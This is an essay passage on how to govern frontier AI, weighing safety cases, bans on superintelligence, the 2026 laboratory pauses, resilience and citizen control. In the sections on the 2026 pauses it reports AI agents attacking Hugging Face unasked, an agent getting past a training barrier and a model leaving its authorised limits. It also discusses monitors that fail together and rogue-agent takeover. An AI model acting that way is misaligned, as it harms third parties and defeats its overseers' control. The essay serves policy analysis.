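A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular setting. The operator has to make the argument, so the burden of proof lies with the operator rather than with those who fear harm. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators now have to identify what could go wrong on their own platforms and convince a regulator that they have controlled these risks.

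A developer of an AI agent might argue that the agent lacks the skills to do serious damage. If tests show that it has them, the developer might argue instead that safeguards would stop any attempt. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of attempts, and their failures are independent, only 1 percent of attempts get past both. But if the same attempts fool both monitors, 10 percent still get through. A good safety case would therefore include evidence that the monitors fail for different reasons. Bengio and colleagues describe such layers of protection as much stronger than any single safeguard, though they recommend no particular policy.

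A system can have a written safety case and still be unsafe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod already had a safety case, but an official review later found that the people who prepared it had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating years of trouble-free use of weaker models as evidence that a stronger one is safe.

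The burden of proof also differs from the *standard* of proof, which is how much proof is enough. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and research organisation, wants a very high standard. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) calls on every country to license AI companies only if they guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems are controllable and safe. Nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a system that does not yet exist, so requiring a guarantee before development would, if taken literally, amount to a ban on new frontier models.

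Drug regulators have a more workable method. Before a company tests a drug in people, they ask for enough evidence from animals to justify a small trial, not a guarantee of safety. They then ask for enough evidence from that trial to justify a larger one. An AI regulator could similarly ask a developer for a modest safety case before training a somewhat larger model, a better one before giving the model internet access, and a full one before releasing it. This suits dangers that grow gradually, but it would protect people less if, as Irving expects, methods that worked at every earlier stage failed at the next.

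Safety cases are more proportionate than a ban because a company that can show its system is safe may go ahead. They are also more demanding than SB 53, which requires developers to disclose their safety plans but not to convince anyone that the plans will work. Their main practical weakness is that governments need staff who can recognise a bad argument, and most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

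### Prohibition until scientists agree

In October 2025 a broad group of scientists, politicians, religious leaders and public figures called for a prohibition on developing *superintelligence*, AI far beyond human ability. Governments would not lift the ban until scientists broadly agreed that development could proceed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The proposal partly answers Hahn's question about what a pause is for, because it specifies what would end one.

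Neither condition is precise. AI researchers disagree too widely about the danger for there to be a consensus on safety now, but nobody has said what share of them would have to agree. If nearly all of them had to agree, a small minority could keep the ban in place for decades.

Regulators would also have to decide which training runs to forbid, although developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Regulators could limit computing power, which they can measure in advance. Casper and colleagues defend such limits for process rules, which at worst make a few companies fill in unnecessary forms. They think a rule that stops development would need a careful comparison of costs and benefits, because computing power is a poor guide to danger.

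In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments already have enough evidence to act and should do so now instead of "waiting for another warning shot". This position avoids Vredenburgh's moral objection to letting policy change depend on people being harmed first. But it does not show that the summer's attacks were warnings of superintelligence rather than of careless testing.

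In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British politician Lord Hunt argues that states have managed comparable agreements before. He cites the 1980s nuclear arms treaty that banned a class of missiles and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 percent of countries have ratified. These are useful precedents for inspection between rivals, but weaker ones for giving up a profitable technology, since chemical weapons had limited military value and the convention left the chemical industry free to make everything else. The arms treaty also ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

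Hunt's other example is that Britain regulated in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in the 1990s before the technology had fully developed. The first IVF child was born in 1978, so the technology had worked for more than a decade before the law came. That delay did little lasting harm, because a mistake at one clinic could not spread to the rest of the world.

### The pauses of 2026 and the call to slow down

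The laboratories paused some of their own work in 2026. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached outside organisations during badly configured tests, halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another OpenAI agent got past a barrier during training, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

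In the cholera example's terms, most of these pauses were prevention rather than precaution, because the companies were responding to failures that had already happened. OpenAI's decision not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October was closer to precaution. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

During these pauses, OpenAI stopped some valuable work while its rivals continued, which weakens the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to stop. But the pauses are poor evidence that a company would stop for years, because they were short or covered only part of OpenAI's activity, and OpenAI itself decides when its safeguards are good enough to start again.

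In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

- *Embedded evaluators* would work inside the companies, check that they keep their safety commitments and report incidents.
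- Leading companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him. In January Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in.

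Whether such an agreement could hold depends on what each company would do if it were sure the others would slow down. Suppose two companies each value slowing together at 3, racing each other at 1, and slowing while the other races at 0. If racing alone is worth 2, each prefers to slow down if the other does, so they need only a way to check, which embedded evaluators might provide. If racing alone is worth 4, each prefers to race whatever the other does, and only penalties could hold the agreement together. These executives' public statements fit the first case, but their companies' conduct fits both, because companies that distrust each other would race in either case. It seems unwise to rely on inspection alone without knowing which case applies.

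Such a slowdown is easier to reverse than the 2025 prohibition and more proportionate to uncertain evidence. It is also vaguer, because Amodei's proposal does not by itself define what pace is too fast.

### The American government's refusal

The American government rejects this approach. President Trump has stressed competition with China, and he rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the United Nations in September 2026. In the same week, Finland and Norway persuaded 20 other countries to join them in declaring that people must keep control of AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI.

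If China carried on regardless, an American pause might give the lead to a rival whose safety standards Americans could not check. This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but it does not apply to a verified agreement that also bound China. A government cannot find out whether such an agreement is possible if it refuses to negotiate.

Other countries still have some influence. Aguirre wants them to shut out of their markets any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. If enough large markets did this, an American developer might find it cheaper to comply everywhere than to build a separate product for each. Market exclusion would have less effect on models that a company used only internally, to speed up its own research.

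### Resilience instead of restriction

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued for putting less effort into restricting AI and more into making society able to withstand it. They described AI as a "normal technology", whose effects would spread over decades as people adapted. They argued that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is hard to enforce and makes society brittle, because the defence fails once one model leaks or another country catches up. They preferred measures such as stronger computer security, better incident reporting, and checks on the later steps an attacker would have to take. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook.

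Such measures need no trigger and no agreement about the probability of a catastrophe. They also protect against dangers unrelated to AI, so people have less reason to regret them if AI proves harmless.

Whether resilience or restriction prevents more harm depends largely on how long the restriction lasts. Suppose criminals attempt 100 serious AI-assisted attacks a year and 10 percent succeed, which makes 100 successful attacks over ten years. A restriction that prevents nine in ten attempts for three years, until the technology spreads anyway, lowers the total to 73. Better defences that cut the success rate to 2 percent from the start lower it to 20. If the restriction held for all ten years, it would lower the total to 10.

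But defences take time to build. If they were ready only after three years, the total would be 44, or 17 if the restriction covered those three years. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that a restriction is a poor permanent defence, but it can be a good temporary one while people build something better.

Resilience is a limited response to the worst scenarios. A society can recover from a failed power grid but not from extinction, and a sufficiently capable AI system might find ways around defences designed for criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such systems will arrive suddenly or escape control easily, and anyone who agrees will find their programme nearly sufficient. Even people who disagree will want most of it, because secure computers and alert institutions would also make a takeover harder.

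### Motives and the suspicion of a cartel

In The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, the economics commentator Martin Wolf lists several self-interested reasons why the heads of leading AI companies might ask for limits on AI. They may want to get relief from a ruinously expensive race, form a comfortable cartel with regulators on its side, forestall outside regulation, or emphasise their importance to national security.

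Amodei's second step looks something like a cartel. Companies that agree to limit their progress are restricting competition, which the law normally forbids because it tends to harm customers. Expensive safety rules can also keep out small rivals.

Wolf supports a slowdown all the same. He thinks caution is rational when risks are unknown, possibly huge and hard to contain. He points out that banks, drug companies and nuclear plants are regulated even though regulation can favour established firms there too. He thinks a takeover of large parts of the internet by rogue agents would be bad enough to justify caution, so his argument does not depend on the risk of extinction. He guesses that companies and governments will do little for now. The worries may then prove exaggerated or come true in full, or a survivable disaster may force governments to act, as the severe birth defects caused by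 the drug thalidomide led Britain to regulate medicines in the 1960s.

His reply seems right but incomplete, because a selfish person can give good advice. The suspicion matters more for how an agreement is designed than for whether to have one. Members of a cartel would set the limits in private, while a genuine safety agreement could let a public body set them, apply them only to the most capable models and forbid members to discuss prices. Companies that wanted only safety would have little reason to object to these conditions. The former Treasury secretaries Hank Paulson and Robert Rubin have suggested a presidential working group on AI that would bring competitors together under government supervision.

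### Who should decide

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise a similar concern about researchers who study existential risk. They argue that the field's most influential approach combines unusual moral views, including the belief that failing to reach a highly advanced technological future would itself be a catastrophe. They think this explains why these researchers have so often recommended research on safe AI and so seldom recommended stopping AI development. They cite a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification as evidence that states can give up a technology.

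They want ordinary citizens to deliberate about which risks to take and to approve policies before governments adopt them. They argue that this is fairer, since everyone would bear the consequences. They also cite research suggesting that diverse groups solve problems better than uniform groups of more capable individuals, and they expect voters to block extreme measures that a small group of experts might talk itself into.

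Governments could well take extreme measures, because almost anything can seem justified if the alternative is extinction. Cremer and Kemp call the tendency of governments to seize emergency powers in a crisis the "stomp reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had wider emergency powers, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. This is only a correlation, which could arise if weak governments both write such powers into law and handle disasters badly.

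They object in particular to Bostrom's suggestion that a world with very dangerous technologies might need constant surveillance of everybody, and argue that banning the technologies would be simpler. A ban also needs some surveillance, but not necessarily of everybody. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, so inspectors could watch only a small number of companies. If developers found ways to train dangerous models on ordinary computers, enforcing a ban would become far more intrusive.

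Public control would not always lead to wiser precautions. Germany's nuclear closures had wide public support, and the coal that replaced the reactors seems to have killed many people. Citizens' assemblies hear evidence from both sides before they vote, which might help them notice such harms, but few governments have to follow an assembly's recommendations.

Elections don't solve the problem either. American voters can replace a president who refuses to slow AI down, but they can also elect another who agrees with him. People in Kenya or Norway would share the consequences of a catastrophe without having a vote on which AI systems a company in California may train.
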